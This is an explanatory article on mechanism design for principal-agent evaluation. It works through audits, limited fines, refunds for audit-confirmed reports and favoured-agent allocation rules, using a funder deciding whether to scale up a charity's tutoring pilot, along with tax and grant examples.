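# Rewarding truthful reports in principal-agent evaluation: audits, punishments and scale-up decisions

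## What is the problem, and what can the principal choose?

In principal-agent evaluation, one party (the principal) must judge a project that another party (the agent) runs and understands better. The agent has private information, called its type, such as whether the project works, and makes a report about it. The principal reads the report, may pay for a check, and then makes a decision the agent cares about. Economists study which rules, announced before the report, make honesty the agent's best choice, and how much the principal gives up by using them. This is part of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set the rules of a game when the players have private information and pursue their own interests.

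Suppose a funder has paid a charity to run a tutoring scheme in a handful of schools and must now decide whether to pay for it across a whole region. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, study pilots used to make this kind of decision. They stress that a funder can do damage by dropping a scheme that works as well as by expanding one that does harm. In their model, nobody lies, and these mistakes come from noise in small samples. The difficulty in the tutoring case is different, because the charity knows how the pilot went and the funder must rely on the charity's report.

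The charity also wants the expansion either way, because it brings staff, budget and standing. If the funder asks whether the program worked and expands whenever the answer is yes, the charity will say yes after both successes and failures, and the funder will learn nothing from the answer. Theoretical work on funding starts from this conflict. *Competing for Capital* (2017) models agents who exaggerate the promise of their projects as they compete for scarce funds, and Boleslavsky and Carlin show in a model of project selection that researchers and NGOs prefer less rigorous evaluation than their donors would like. These results describe incentives and do not measure how often real charities exaggerate.

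To get an informative answer, the funder has to make a false yes worth less than a true one. It can do this with an audit, which in the simplest models costs money and reveals the agent's type without error. Here, the funder might send its own evaluators to test the pupils again.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, began the formal theory of such checks. In one reading of his model, an investor finances a firm whose return only the firm can see unless someone pays to verify it. If audits cannot be random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum without an audit unless it reports that it did badly, in which case an audit follows and the investor accepts less. Audits fall on reports of low returns because the borrower is tempted to understate them. Since the charity is tempted to claim success, the funder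 should instead audit reports of success.

Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, trace the line of work from Townsend through models of tax-like payments to models in which no money changes hands. The last group includes the closest published work to the funder's problem, Erlanson and Kleiner's *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019). Its principal either adopts a new policy or keeps the status quo, cannot pay anyone for information, and can verify any agent's claim at a cost before deciding. One of the paper's examples is the European Commission's review of large mergers, where the Commission can investigate the merging firms' claims of efficiencies.

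### Commitment, equilibrium and limited punishment

The funder first chooses and announces a rule that sets how often it will audit, how likely it is to scale up the project after each combination of report and audit result, and what fine, if any, the charity pays if an audit shows it lied. The charity, which knows whether the project is good or bad, then reports "good" or "bad". The funder audits the report with the announced probability, then applies the rule to decide on scale-up and any fine.

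A funder can scale up "with probability one half" by holding a lottery. Paying for the scheme in half of the region gives the same results in the calculations below, provided that half an expansion brings each side half the gain or loss of a full one.

Commitment is the funder's ability to bind itself to all this in advance. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) requires a regulator's audits to be enforceable commitments, because a regulator who expects every report to be true has no reason to pay for an audit once the report is in. The same applies to a funder, and if the charity foresees this, the threat of an audit is no longer credible. Most of the theory assumes that the principal can commit. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), for example, the principal fixes an audit probability for every possible report before any agent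 submits one.

In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by acting differently, given what everyone else does. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) defines it for mechanisms as a set of messages, one per participant, each of which maximizes its sender's expected payoff given the others' messages. With one agent and a committed principal, the charity simply sends the report with the higher expected payoff under the announced rule, and the funder can work out in advance which one that will be.

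Punishment is limited when there is a maximum the funder can make the charity lose. The law or the charity's wealth can set this maximum. It can also depend on timing, since a funder that audits before it decides can still withhold the expansion.

### The running example

The following numbers make the trade-offs concrete.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| π | probability that the project is good | 0.4 |
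| | funder's gain from scaling up a good project | 10 |
| | funder's loss from scaling up a bad project | 10 |
| | cost of one audit | 1 |
| p | probability of an audit after a "good" report | at most 0.5 |
| | agent's value of scale-up, whatever the type | 1 |
| b | scale-up probability after a "bad" report | funder's choice |
| u | scale-up probability after an unaudited "good" report | funder's choice |
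| v | scale-up probability after a confirmed "good" report | funder's choice |
| F | fine on a proven liar, who also gets no scale-up | 0 at first |

The ceiling on p represents a shortage of evaluators. The funder does not audit "bad" reports, because a charity that wants scale-up has no reason to report a good project as "bad" as long as a "good" report leaves it at least as well off.

Now take a charity whose project is bad. If it admits this, it gets scale-up with probability b, which is worth b to it. If it claims success, there are two possibilities. With probability 1 − p no audit comes, and the charity gets scale-up with probability u. With probability p the audit exposes the lie, and the charity gets no scale-up and pays F. The lie is therefore worth (1 − p)u − pF, and the charity tells the truth when

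b ≥ (1 − p)u − pF.

This is the truth-telling condition, which economists call an incentive-compatibility constraint. With F = 0, it is the one-agent form of Erlanson and Kleiner's condition: among agents who want the policy, the lowest chance of getting it by reporting honestly must be at least as high as the chance of getting it without an audit under any report. The probability v does not appear because a bad project can never yield a confirmed "good" report. This is why a reward for confirmed reports is attractive. A charity with a good project has its own condition, (1 − p)u + pv ≥ b, which holds easily in what follows.

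Suppose the funder accepts every "good" report that an audit does not refute, so that u = v = 1, and audits as often as it can, so that p = 0.5. With no fine, the condition becomes b ≥ 0.5, so to get honest reports the funder must scale up at least half of the projects whose managers report failure.

The funder earns more by funding half of the admitted failures (b = 0.5) than by refusing them all (b = 0). With b = 0.5, charities report honestly. Good projects bring in 0.4 × 10 = 4, bad ones lose 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3, and auditing half of the good reports costs 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2, so the funder earns 0.8. With b = 0, every charity with a bad project claims success, because a lie is worth 0.5 to it and the truth is worth nothing. The funder then audits half of all reports, at a cost of 0.5. Half of the liars escape the audit, so bad projects still lose 3, and the funder earns 0.5.

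| Rule | Scale-up chance, good project | Scale-up chance, bad project | Audit cost | Funder earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never scale up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always scale up, no audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| b = 0, bad agents lie | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b = 0.5, everyone honest | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A funder that could see the truth for free would earn 4, so private information greatly reduces its earnings here, to 0.8. Most of the loss comes from the limit on audits. If the funder keeps u = v = 1 and sets b as low as honest reporting allows, it earns −2 + 5.6p. It must audit about 36 percent of "good" reports to break even, and would earn 3.6 if it could audit all of them. The funder may be able to earn more than 0.8 even with limited audits, because u = 1 was an assumption and refusing some unaudited honest claims may increase its earnings.

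Under the honest rule with b = 0.5, a charity with a bad project is indifferent between telling the truth and lying, and the calculation assumes it tells the truth. A cautious funder would leave a margin. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* includes one to guard against small gains from lying that the model leaves out. In the example, raising b to 0.51 costs the funder only an extra 0.06.

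The larger worry is commitment, because the funder has promised an even chance of scale-up to a project that it now knows will lose 10, and has promised to pay for audits that will never catch anyone. Refusing a proven liar requires no special commitment, since the funder does not want to expand a bad project anyway. Erlanson and Kleiner find the same in their model, where the principal must commit to the audits and to some decisions it would rather not take, but does not need unreasonable penalties.

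### Why theorists look only at truthful rules

The funder could have considered many other rules, such as asking for a score out of a hundred, holding several rounds of questions, or expecting exaggeration and discounting for it. There are too many such rules to search through, but the revelation principle makes the search unnecessary. Whatever a principal can achieve in equilibrium under any rule, including rules under which agents lie, it can also achieve under a rule that simply asks agents for their type and makes the truth their best answer.

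Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives a short proof of the revelation principle. It starts with any rule and any equilibrium under that rule, including one in which agents lie. A trustworthy mediator then asks each agent for the truth, works out the report that the agent would have made, and feeds that report into the old rule. If all the agents tell the mediator the truth, each gets what he got before. An agent who could gain by deceiving the mediator could also have gained by departing from his own plan in the original game, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

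The last two rules in the table illustrate the proof. When b = 0, charities with bad projects claim success, and half of them are audited while the other half get their expansion. A mediator can reproduce this with honest reports by treating a charity that admits its project is bad as if it had said "good", auditing it half the time and letting it through otherwise. The charity's chance of expansion is still 0.5, so it loses nothing by being honest. But the funder now knows which projects are bad before any audit, so it can skip those audits and toss a coin to decide whether each one expands. This saves 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.3, which is the whole difference between earning 0.5 and earning 0.8.

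Truthful rules also simplify the choice of penalty. Nobody lies under them, so the funder never imposes the penalty for lying, and a harsher one makes lying less tempting without leaving the funder worse off. Erlanson and Kleiner therefore assume the harshest penalty available, which in their model is the outcome the liar did not want.

According to the Nobel Prize's account, Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it by the end of the decade. Townsend's 1979 paper used its own version of the argument, which covered contracts without random audits. His later paper, *Information constrained insurance*, extended the general method to costly audits, including those whose probability varies with the report.

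The principle has limits. It guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium of the truthful rule, and the same rule may have other, worse ones. It also requires that every type can send every report. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) notes that the principle can fail when some agents cannot make some claims, for instance because they lack a required document. This problem does not arise in the example, because the charity can always say "good". The principal also has to know the odds, and the example relies on the funder knowing that π = 0.4. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) show that when a planner does not know how the agents' types are distributed, no single truthful rule can serve for every distribution.

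None of this makes honesty cheap. The funder in the example gets truthful reports and still expands half of the failures.

### Why unlimited fines would make the problem trivial

With u = v = 1 and p = 0.5, a fine of F = 0.5 lowers the required b to 0.25 and raises the funder's earnings to 2.3. At F = 1, the funder can refuse every admitted failure, still get honest reports, and earn 3.8. Larger fines let the funder audit less, because honesty with b = 0 requires only p = 1/(1 + F). A fine of 9 lets it audit one "good" report in ten and earn 3.96, and a fine of 99 lets it audit one in a hundred and earn 3.996. As the fine grows, the funder's earnings approach 4, which is what it would earn if it saw the truth for free.

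This logic goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), which assumes that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. A risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome, expects Y − pf if he gains Y and faces a fine f with probability p. Deterrence then depends only on the product pf. Since catching people costs money and, in this model, raising a fine does not, society does best to push p towards zero and raise f to compensate. Townsend found that the audit probability can likewise fall almost to zero if the agent's possible loss is unlimited. It can't reach zero, because without any audits nothing would deter a lie.

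Nobody runs a grant programme this way, and Becker gave some of the reasons. A rare but enormous fine deters offenders who enjoy risk less than a frequent moderate one does, and he read the evidence on serious crimes as suggesting that those offenders do enjoy risk. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the penalty is very harsh. The most obvious obstacle is that people cannot pay more than they have. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*, credit Becker with the first proof that the best fine on a risk-neutral person equals that person's entire wealth, so wealth sets the upper limit on F. That limit is low for a small charity that has already spent its grant.

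That is why the example starts at F = 0. With no fine, the funder can take only the expansion, worth 1, from a liar, and only because it audits before deciding whether to scale up. This timing is central for Dai and colleagues, who call the punishment "unlimited" when the planner audits first and can leave a liar with nothing, and "limited" when the agent already holds the resource before the audit. (In the running example, even the "unlimited" punishment is bounded, since a liar who gets nothing loses only 1.) If the funder could audit only after scaling up, a caught liar would keep the expansion and the truth-telling condition would become b ≥ u − pF. With no fine, this becomes b ≥ u, so admitted failures would need at least the same chance of expansion as claimed successes, and the audits would deter nobody from lying.

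## Why reward an honest report after an audit confirms it?

A principal that already takes as much as it can from proven liars can still encourage honesty by paying for it. It should pay only after an audit confirms the report, because if it paid everyone who sent a particular report, liars would send that report too and collect the money. When money can change hands, the best rules often work this way, charging agents somewhat more when no audit takes place and returning some or all of the money to agents whose reports turn out to be true.

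In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) worked this out for a principal that wants part of an agent's wealth but does not know how much the agent has. Their main application is income tax. They also have in mind a manager whose subordinates hold back some of their divisions' output, and the brigands in Kurosawa's film *The Seven Samurai*, who demand tribute from a village and can plunder it, though at a cost.

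### The model

The agent knows his own wealth, x. The principal knows only which wealth levels are possible and how common each one is. Before the agent reports, the principal announces three schedules:

- t(x), the tax on an agent who reports x and gets no audit
- p(x), the probability that a report of x leads to an audit
- f(x), the amount an agent pays in place of the tax if an audit confirms his report of x

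If f(x) is below t(x), the difference is a rebate for honesty. As before, audits are costly and always accurate. The model leaves out any effect of the tax on how hard people work.

No agent can pay more than he owns, so the principal threatens to take everything from an agent proven to have lied. This limit also rules out some lies, because an agent cannot claim a wealth level if he could not pay the tax on it. Border and Sobel therefore have to prove their own version of the revelation principle.

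An agent with wealth x tells the truth if, for every other report y whose tax he could pay,

x − [(1 − p(x))t(x) + p(x)f(x)] ≥ (1 − p(y))(x − t(y)).

The left side is what he keeps on average by being honest. The right side is what he keeps on average by falsely reporting y, which is x − t(y) if he isn't audited and nothing if he is. The confirmed payment f(y) does not appear on the right because an audit never confirms a false report. The funder's v, the scale-up probability after a confirmed "good" report, was missing from the charity's truth-telling condition for the same reason.

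### How a refund lets the principal collect more

Suppose agents have wealth of either 1 or 3. The principal audits a report of 1 with probability 0.2, never audits a report of 3, and may take no more than 0.5 on average from poor agents. It can collect the 0.5 as a flat payment, or it can charge 0.625 and refund all of it if an audit confirms the report.

| | Flat payment | Refund after audit |
|---|---|---|
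| Poor agent pays if unaudited | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Poor agent pays if audited | 0.5 | 0 |
| Poor agent pays on average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rich agent keeps on average by lying | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Most the principal can charge a rich agent | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Under the flat payment, a rich agent who claims to be poor keeps 2.5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses everything. The lie is worth 2.0 to him on average, so he will tell the truth only if he then pays at most 1.0. Under the refund rule, he keeps only 2.375 if he isn't audited, so the lie is worth 0.8 × 2.375 = 1.9 and the principal can charge him 1.1 for an honest report. The principal does this without extra audits, and the poor pay the same on average as before.

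Rewarding a confirmed report lets the principal shift the poor agent's payments to the unaudited case, where a liar pays too. For every 0.1 that the principal adds to the unaudited payment, it can cut the confirmed payment by 0.4 and leave the poor agent no worse off on average. This costs the liar 0.08 on average, because he pays the increase and never gets the refund. Border and Sobel show that an efficient scheme makes this shift as large as possible. For every report that the principal sometimes audits, either the tax takes the agent's whole wealth or the principal takes nothing after a confirming audit.

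Honest agents therefore prefer to be audited, or at least do not mind it. The poor agent in the example pays nothing if audited and 0.625 otherwise.

The funder in the running example could do the same if the charity could pay a fee. An expansion is worth 1 to the charity. Suppose the funder charges 0.4 for every expansion it grants on an unaudited "good" report, and pays a bonus of 0.4 along with the expansion when an audit confirms the report. Since the funder audits half of all "good" reports, a charity with a good project breaks even on the fee and bonus on average. For a charity with a bad project, the value of lying falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. The funder then has to expand only 30 percent of admitted failures instead of half, and its earnings rise from 0.8 to 2.0. With a fee and bonus of 1, it could refuse every admitted failure and earn 3.8, as much as it would with a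 fine of 1 on proven liars. But part of what a charity gains from an expansion, such as its standing, is not money it can hand over.

### Who gets audited and who gets the refund

Border and Sobel's results hold for every scheme they call audit efficient, meaning no other scheme raises as much revenue with less auditing. A principal with any sensible goal would choose such a scheme, whether the goal is to maximize revenue after audit costs or to meet a budget with as few audits as possible. The results also do not depend on how common each level of wealth is.

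They illustrate the model with three levels of wealth and an audit cost of 1. If the principal can refund a payment but cannot add a prize to it, this scheme earns the most:

| Wealth | Share of agents | Tax if unaudited | Audit probability | Payment if confirmed | Agent keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.2 | 0 | no audits | 0.8 |

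As reported wealth rises, taxes rise and audits become rarer. Low reports carry low taxes, so people are tempted to underreport, and the principal has to audit low reports more often. It never audits the highest report, since nobody gains by overstating his wealth. Audits depend on reported wealth rather than actual wealth, although the rule may seem to single out the poor. A tax authority can also apply the rule within an occupation or neighbourhood, so that it audits people who report little for their group.

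The agent with wealth 2 gets the refund, so he keeps everything if he is audited and hands over everything if he is not. An agent with wealth 3 keeps 0.8 if he tells the truth. Claiming to own 2 would also leave him 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 on average, and claiming to own 1 would leave him 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so he gains nothing from either lie.

Border and Sobel find that if there is any auditing, the poorest agents always lose everything and get no refund. These agents cannot claim to be poorer than they are, so the principal can take more from them without tempting them to lie. In the two-type example, the poor kept half their wealth only because of the added limit of 0.5. Without it, the principal would take 1 from every poor agent, audited or not, and could charge the rich 1.4. A positive refund therefore requires either an agent in the middle of the range or some outside reason to spare the poorest.

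We can find how much the refund is worth in the three-type example by working out the best the principal can do under simpler rules.

| Rule | Revenue minus audit costs |
|---|---|
| Take 1 from everyone and never audit | 1.00 |
| Demand 2, and audit everyone who pays less | 1.00 |
| Random audits, same payment whether audited or not | 1.04 |
| Random audits with refunds | 1.10 |
| See everyone's wealth for free | 1.75 |

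The refund adds about 0.06, mostly because the principal has to audit the middle report only 20 percent of the time, instead of 41 percent without refunds.

The second rule in the table is the debt contract from Townsend's model. Border and Sobel prove that efficient schemes without random audits always take this form, which includes no refunds. If the principal audits a report every time, no liar pays the unaudited tax on it. Raising that tax therefore doesn't deter lies, so refunds are useful only when some honest reports go unchecked.

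### Why the reward needs a limit

The largest reward in the scheme above is a full refund. A principal that could add a prize would earn more by auditing less often and giving larger rewards. Border and Sobel describe a family of schemes for the same three types in which the principal audits the middle report with probability ε and earns 9/8 − ε/8. The scheme in the table has ε = 0.2. With ε = 0.01, an honest agent with wealth 2 who is audited gets his money back plus a prize of 47.5, and the principal earns 1.124. With ε = 0.001, the prize is 497.5.

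No scheme in this family is best. A smaller ε is always better, but at ε = 0 the principal would never audit the middle report, so nobody could win the prize. The principal can therefore get as close as it likes to 1.125 without reaching it. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *The Division of Surplus and the Burden of Proof*, find the same problem in a more general model when the principal has unlimited funds. They point out that the principal can't avoid it by paying the prize without an audit, since that would attract liars.

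This resembles Becker's argument for huge fines at tiny probabilities, but prizes achieve much less because truthful agents sometimes win them, whereas they never pay a fine. As ε shrinks, the prize's average cost per agent with wealth 2 approaches 0.5. Even unlimited prizes therefore bring the principal only to 1.125 in this example, compared with the 1.75 it would collect if it could see everyone's wealth.

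Border and Sobel rule out large prizes because a principal cannot pay out more than it has. Agents would not believe a promise of such prizes, and the approach works only if they trust the principal's promises. Border and Sobel therefore require each agent's net payment to the principal to be at least zero, which allows a full refund but nothing more. They admit that zero is somewhat arbitrary, but any other fixed limit would lead to the same kind of scheme. In their example, the limit costs the principal only 0.025.

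Even an ordinary refund requires some trust, because the principal can save both the cost of the audit and the refund it expects to owe by skipping the audit. Insurance models in which the insurer cannot commit to audits lead to quite different contracts. Institut Louis Bachelier's *How effective is the fight against insurance fraud?* describes a model in which the best contract pays the same whether or not the insurer checks the claim. In Bourgeon and Picard's *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers* (2012), the insurer may cut the payment on an honest claim, because the saving gives it a reason to audit.

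Rewarding only audited agents also raises a fairness problem. If two agents in the two-type example are equally poor and equally honest, one randomly chosen for audit pays nothing, while one who isn't chosen pays 0.625. Border conceded this in the Los Angeles Times article *Reward for Truth on a 1040 Could Pay, Study Finds*, saying that Congress might object to a system that gave nothing to honest taxpayers who were not audited.

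### Which refund to use first

A principal can also give money back without an audit. In the three-type scheme, the richest agent pays 2.2 out of 3 without being audited, which amounts to handing over 3 and getting 0.8 back. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025) describe the whole model this way in *Tight Samurai Accountant*. The agent hands over everything he claims to own, and the principal then pays a refund that can depend on whether it audited him.

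Honest agents need to keep something, and richer ones need to keep more, because they have more to gain by hiding wealth. Kattwinkel and Preusser show that the principal should first provide this through the refund it pays after an audit confirms the report. It should pay refunds without an audit only once that first refund reaches its upper limit, which is the agent's whole payment plus whatever funds of its own the principal has. The unaudited refund comes second because an agent who falsely reports y and escapes an audit also collects the unaudited refund for y. Raising it makes the lie more attractive, so the principal has to audit more.

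In the three-type scheme, the poorest agent gets no refund. The middle agent gets the largest possible refund if audited and none otherwise. The richest agent gets a refund without an audit, which is harmless because no richer agent could copy his report to hide wealth. With many types, some agents below the top also need unaudited refunds. These refunds give richer agents more reason to underreport their wealth, and the principal bears the cost.

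In *The Division of Surplus and the Burden of Proof*, the agent can also obtain proof at his own expense, for instance by hiring an accountant. The principal rewards him for proof that he handed over everything, and the refund without proof again comes last. The poorest agents do better in this model. When a little effort to obtain proof costs almost nothing and there are types just below the richest, every type is left with something under the best scheme, and no report is certain to be audited.

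### Agents who dislike risk

So far, agents have cared only about their average payment. A refund that depends on a random audit is a gamble, and most people would want compensation for taking it. The case for refunds would be weak if it required agents to be indifferent to risk.

Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, study a principal that wants to redistribute income among taxpayers and can observe an individual's income at a cost. Border and Sobel, who discuss an earlier version of the paper, note that its taxpayers are risk averse. Mookherjee and Png find that in very general circumstances the principal should audit some reports at random and reward the audited taxpayers it finds were truthful. The same analysis applies to insurers that can check their customers' incomes after a loss.

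The two-type example shows why the result still holds. Suppose agents value an amount of money at its square root, so each extra unit matters less to them than the one before. With a flat payment of 0.5, the principal can now charge the rich 1.4, because they are more afraid of losing everything. The table compares two refunds that each leave the poor exactly as satisfied as the flat payment did.

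| | Flat payment | Partial refund | Full refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor agent pays if unaudited | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Poor agent pays if audited | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Poor agent pays on average | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.479 |
| Most the principal can charge a rich agent | 1.400 | 1.432 | 1.463 |

The principal now has to compensate the poor for the gamble by taking less from them on average. But the partial refund brings in half of the extra revenue from the rich at a quarter of the cost, because a small gamble bothers a risk-averse person very little, while the deterrent effect on liars grows in proportion to the increase in the unaudited payment. Some refund is therefore worth paying, though usually not the largest one possible. Border and Sobel likewise conclude that when agents are risk averse, honest ones still prefer to be audited, but it is generally no longer efficient to set the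 tax at its upper limit or the confirmed payment at its lower limit.

Risk aversion can also solve the problem of unlimited prizes. Someone who values money at its square root puts a value of 0.1 on a one-in-a-hundred chance of 100, but only 0.01 on a one-in-ten-thousand chance of 10,000. Larger but rarer prizes therefore motivate less, so the principal has no reason to keep raising the prize. As Border and Sobel report, Mookherjee and Png prove that a best scheme exists even without a limit on rewards, provided that the value of a sum divided by the sum falls towards zero as the sum grows.

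Other parts of the theory are less certain when agents are risk-averse. Audits still become rarer as taxes rise, but Border and Sobel could confirm that taxes rise with wealth only when there are two levels of income. Their general proof requires risk-neutral agents.

### Audits that make mistakes

Border and Sobel assume that an audit always finds the truth. Real audits fail in two ways, and the two-type example, still with risk-neutral agents, shows how each affects the refund.

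An audit can clear a liar, who then collects the refund. If this happens to a fifth of audited liars, the principal can charge the rich 0.98 with the refund and 0.90 without it. The advantage of the refund shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, and it disappears only if audits never catch a liar.

Auditors can also mistake honest agents for liars. Suppose they make this mistake with a tenth of the honest poor they audit, and take everything those agents own. Under the refund rule, the principal then has to lower the unaudited payment to 0.6 to keep the average payment at 0.5. It can charge the rich 1.08, compared with 0.99 under a flat payment adjusted in the same way. The poor still prefer to be audited, since they lose 0.1 on average if audited and pay 0.6 if not. That would change only if auditors got at least half of the honest cases wrong, although a risk-averse agent would stop preferring an audit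 at a much lower error rate.

So moderate errors reduce the refund's value but don't make it harmful. Agents' preference for being audited is easier to overturn, particularly if they differ in how likely they think an audit is to catch them. Border and Sobel note that some agents would rather avoid an audit in this case, but add that this does not rule out rebates.

### Agents who never lie

In the Los Angeles Times, Border described everyone in the model as gaming the system. He and Sobel remark in the paper that if some agents always told the truth, whatever the incentives, and the principal could not identify them, some of the others might lie in spite of the consequences. They cite work by Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in which some taxpayers are honest, the tax authority cannot commit to its audits, and people with high incomes sometimes misreport.

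The two-type example shows that this can happen even when the principal can commit. Suppose a fifth of the rich are honest by nature. If the principal keeps charging 1.1 for a report of 3, every rich agent tells the truth. If it raises the charge to 3, the naturally honest still report their wealth and lose all of it, while the rest claim to be poor. These liars pay 1.1 on average, because the fifth of them who are audited lose 3 and the others pay 0.625. If an audit costs 1, the principal also spends an extra 0.2 per liar. After audit costs, it collects 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.32 per rich agent, compared with 1.1 under the rule that keeps everyone honest.

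With these numbers, the principal does better by tolerating lies once about one rich agent in ten is honest by nature. The revelation principle does not rule this out, because naturally honest agents cannot send a false report. The refund for confirmed poverty is still worthwhile, because if the principal dropped it and went back to a flat payment of 0.5, each liar would pay 1.0 on average instead of 1.1.

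## How should scale-up probabilities be set when no money changes hands?

Many funders can neither charge fees nor pay bonuses. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, note that it would be odd for a funding agency to ask researchers to pay for their grants. Allocating by price could also select the wrong project, since the agent willing to pay the most may not have the project worth the most to the principal. Without money, the funder in the running example can reward a report only by raising the chance of scale-up and punish it only by lowering that chance.

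### Lotteries without audits

If the funder cannot audit, honest reporting requires b = u, because otherwise every charity would send whichever report brought the higher chance of expansion. Since expanding every project loses 2 on average, the funder does best to expand none. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) states the general condition that if the agent's gain from a decision does not depend on what he privately knows, every report must give him the same expected payoff.

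Two decisions can be worth the same to the agent and still differ in value to the principal. In Iakovlev's example, an audit company gives a bank a score between 0 and 1 and wants only banks with high standards to get high scores. The bank wants a high score whatever its standards, but it dislikes risk, valuing a score of a at √a. The company's best policy, which Iakovlev calls "firm-but-fair", gives a bank that reports high standards a lottery between scores of 1 and 0, and gives a bank that reports low standards a modest score for certain. The lottery has the higher average score, but its risk makes it worth exactly the same to the bank as the certain score.

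The funder can copy this if the charity values an expansion to a share a of the region at √a, while the funder's own gain or loss stays proportional to a. After a "good" report, the funder holds a lottery that gives the charity the whole region with probability 1/3 and nothing otherwise. After a "bad" report, it pays for one ninth of the region for certain. Either report is worth 1/3 to the charity, and the funder earns 4 × 1/3 − 6 × 1/9 = 0.67 without auditing. This gain comes entirely from the charity's dislike of risk. If the charity's value were also proportional to a, equal payoffs would mean equal average expansions, and the funder would again earn zero.

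The policy is also fragile, because the charity gains nothing by telling the truth. If every charity said "good", the funder would lose 0.67 on average. Iakovlev proves that a fully committed principal in this setting cannot guarantee itself more than it would get with no reports.

He finds that a principal can get a better guarantee by leaving itself some discretion. In his simplest case, the principal is bound half the time to a rule that gives 1 after "high" and 0 after "low", and otherwise does what it thinks best. Agents will use both messages only if the two are worth the same, so the principal, when free to choose, must favour "low" by as much as the rule favours "high". It will do so only if it is sure that "low" comes from high types. Apart from the equilibrium in which everyone sends the same message, the only equilibrium has every agent reporting the opposite of the truth and the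 principal, when free to choose, taking each message to mean its opposite. In exchange for this information, the principal rewards exactly the wrong agents whenever the rule binds.

### Checking before the decision

Audits let the funder make expansion depend on a result that a liar cannot fake. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (Chen, Hu and Yang, 2022) describes the best rule for a principal with one agent and no limit on the number of checks. The principal either gives the agent the object without any check or checks every claim it would act on. In the second case, the agent always gets the object if the check confirms its claim, and gets nothing if its value does not cover the cost of the check.

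The funder would therefore set b = 0 if it could audit every "good" report, which gives the 3.6 calculated earlier. It would skip audits and expand everything only if more than about 91 percent of projects were good, because audits would then cost more than they saved by stopping the few bad projects.

Ben-Porath and colleagues study several agents who compete for one object, such as towns that want a new hospital. Each agent alone knows how much the principal would gain by giving him the object, but the principal can check this at a cost before deciding. Suppose two charities, A and B, want the same grant. Each project is worth between 0 and 10 to the funder, with all values equally likely, and an audit costs 1.

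Always auditing the higher claim would make both charities honest but cost the funder 1 every time. The funder saves money by choosing a favoured agent in advance, say A, and giving it the grant without an audit whenever B's claim is low. When B's claim is high, the funder audits the higher of the two claims and awards the grant if that claim is true. A has no reason to lie, because it wins whatever it says when B's claim is low and otherwise wins only if an audit confirms its claim. B never wins without an audit, so it has no reason to lie either.

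To set the threshold, the funder compares two options after hearing B's claim. Giving the grant to A unaudited is worth 5 on average. Auditing the higher claim is worth the average of the higher value, minus 1. The two are equal when B claims 4.47, so the funder should favour A up to that point. In general, if t is the favoured agent's value and c the cost of checking him, the threshold v solves

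E(t) = E[max(t − c, v)],

and another agent must claim a value, net of the cost of checking him, above v. Here v is 3.47.

| Rule for two charities | Share of cases audited | Funder earns |
|---|---|---|
| Give the grant to A, no audits | 0% | 5.00 |
| Always audit the higher claim | 100% | 5.67 |
| Favour A unless B claims more than 4.47 | 55% | 5.97 |
| See both values for free | none needed | 6.67 |

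Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no rule, however many rounds of questions and checks it uses, beats the best favoured-agent rule. The principal should favour an agent who is expensive to check, has a better distribution of values, or is more predictable, because checking that agent yields less for its cost. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, which extends this work, reports in its 2024 literature review that a principal with m objects should favour m agents in the same way.

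In the example, A wins 60 percent of the time, but a favoured agent can also win rarely. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe one who is worth 1 on average and very costly to check. His rival costs almost nothing to check and is worth between 0.99 and 1.99. The favoured agent wins slightly more than 1 percent of the time, because the rival's claim almost always passes the threshold. The favoured agent would still do no better, and usually worse, if the principal favoured the rival instead.

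A principal that knows only each agent's average value has less use for checks. Chen and colleagues show that it can get the best guaranteed result across all distributions with those averages by simply giving the object to the agent with the highest average.

The same threshold appears when agents share one decision. In Erlanson and Kleiner's model, each agent can cast a plain vote for or against a policy, or claim a specific gain or loss that the principal may check. A plain vote carries a default weight, and a specific claim counts for its stated size minus the cost of checking it. The principal adds up the weights and checks a claim only if replacing it with a plain vote would change the decision. When there are two agents and the principal maximizes their total welfare, a supporter's default weight solves the equation above. If supporters' gains are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and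 a check costs 1, a plain vote in favour counts as 3.47, and only supporters with gains above 4.47 make specific claims.

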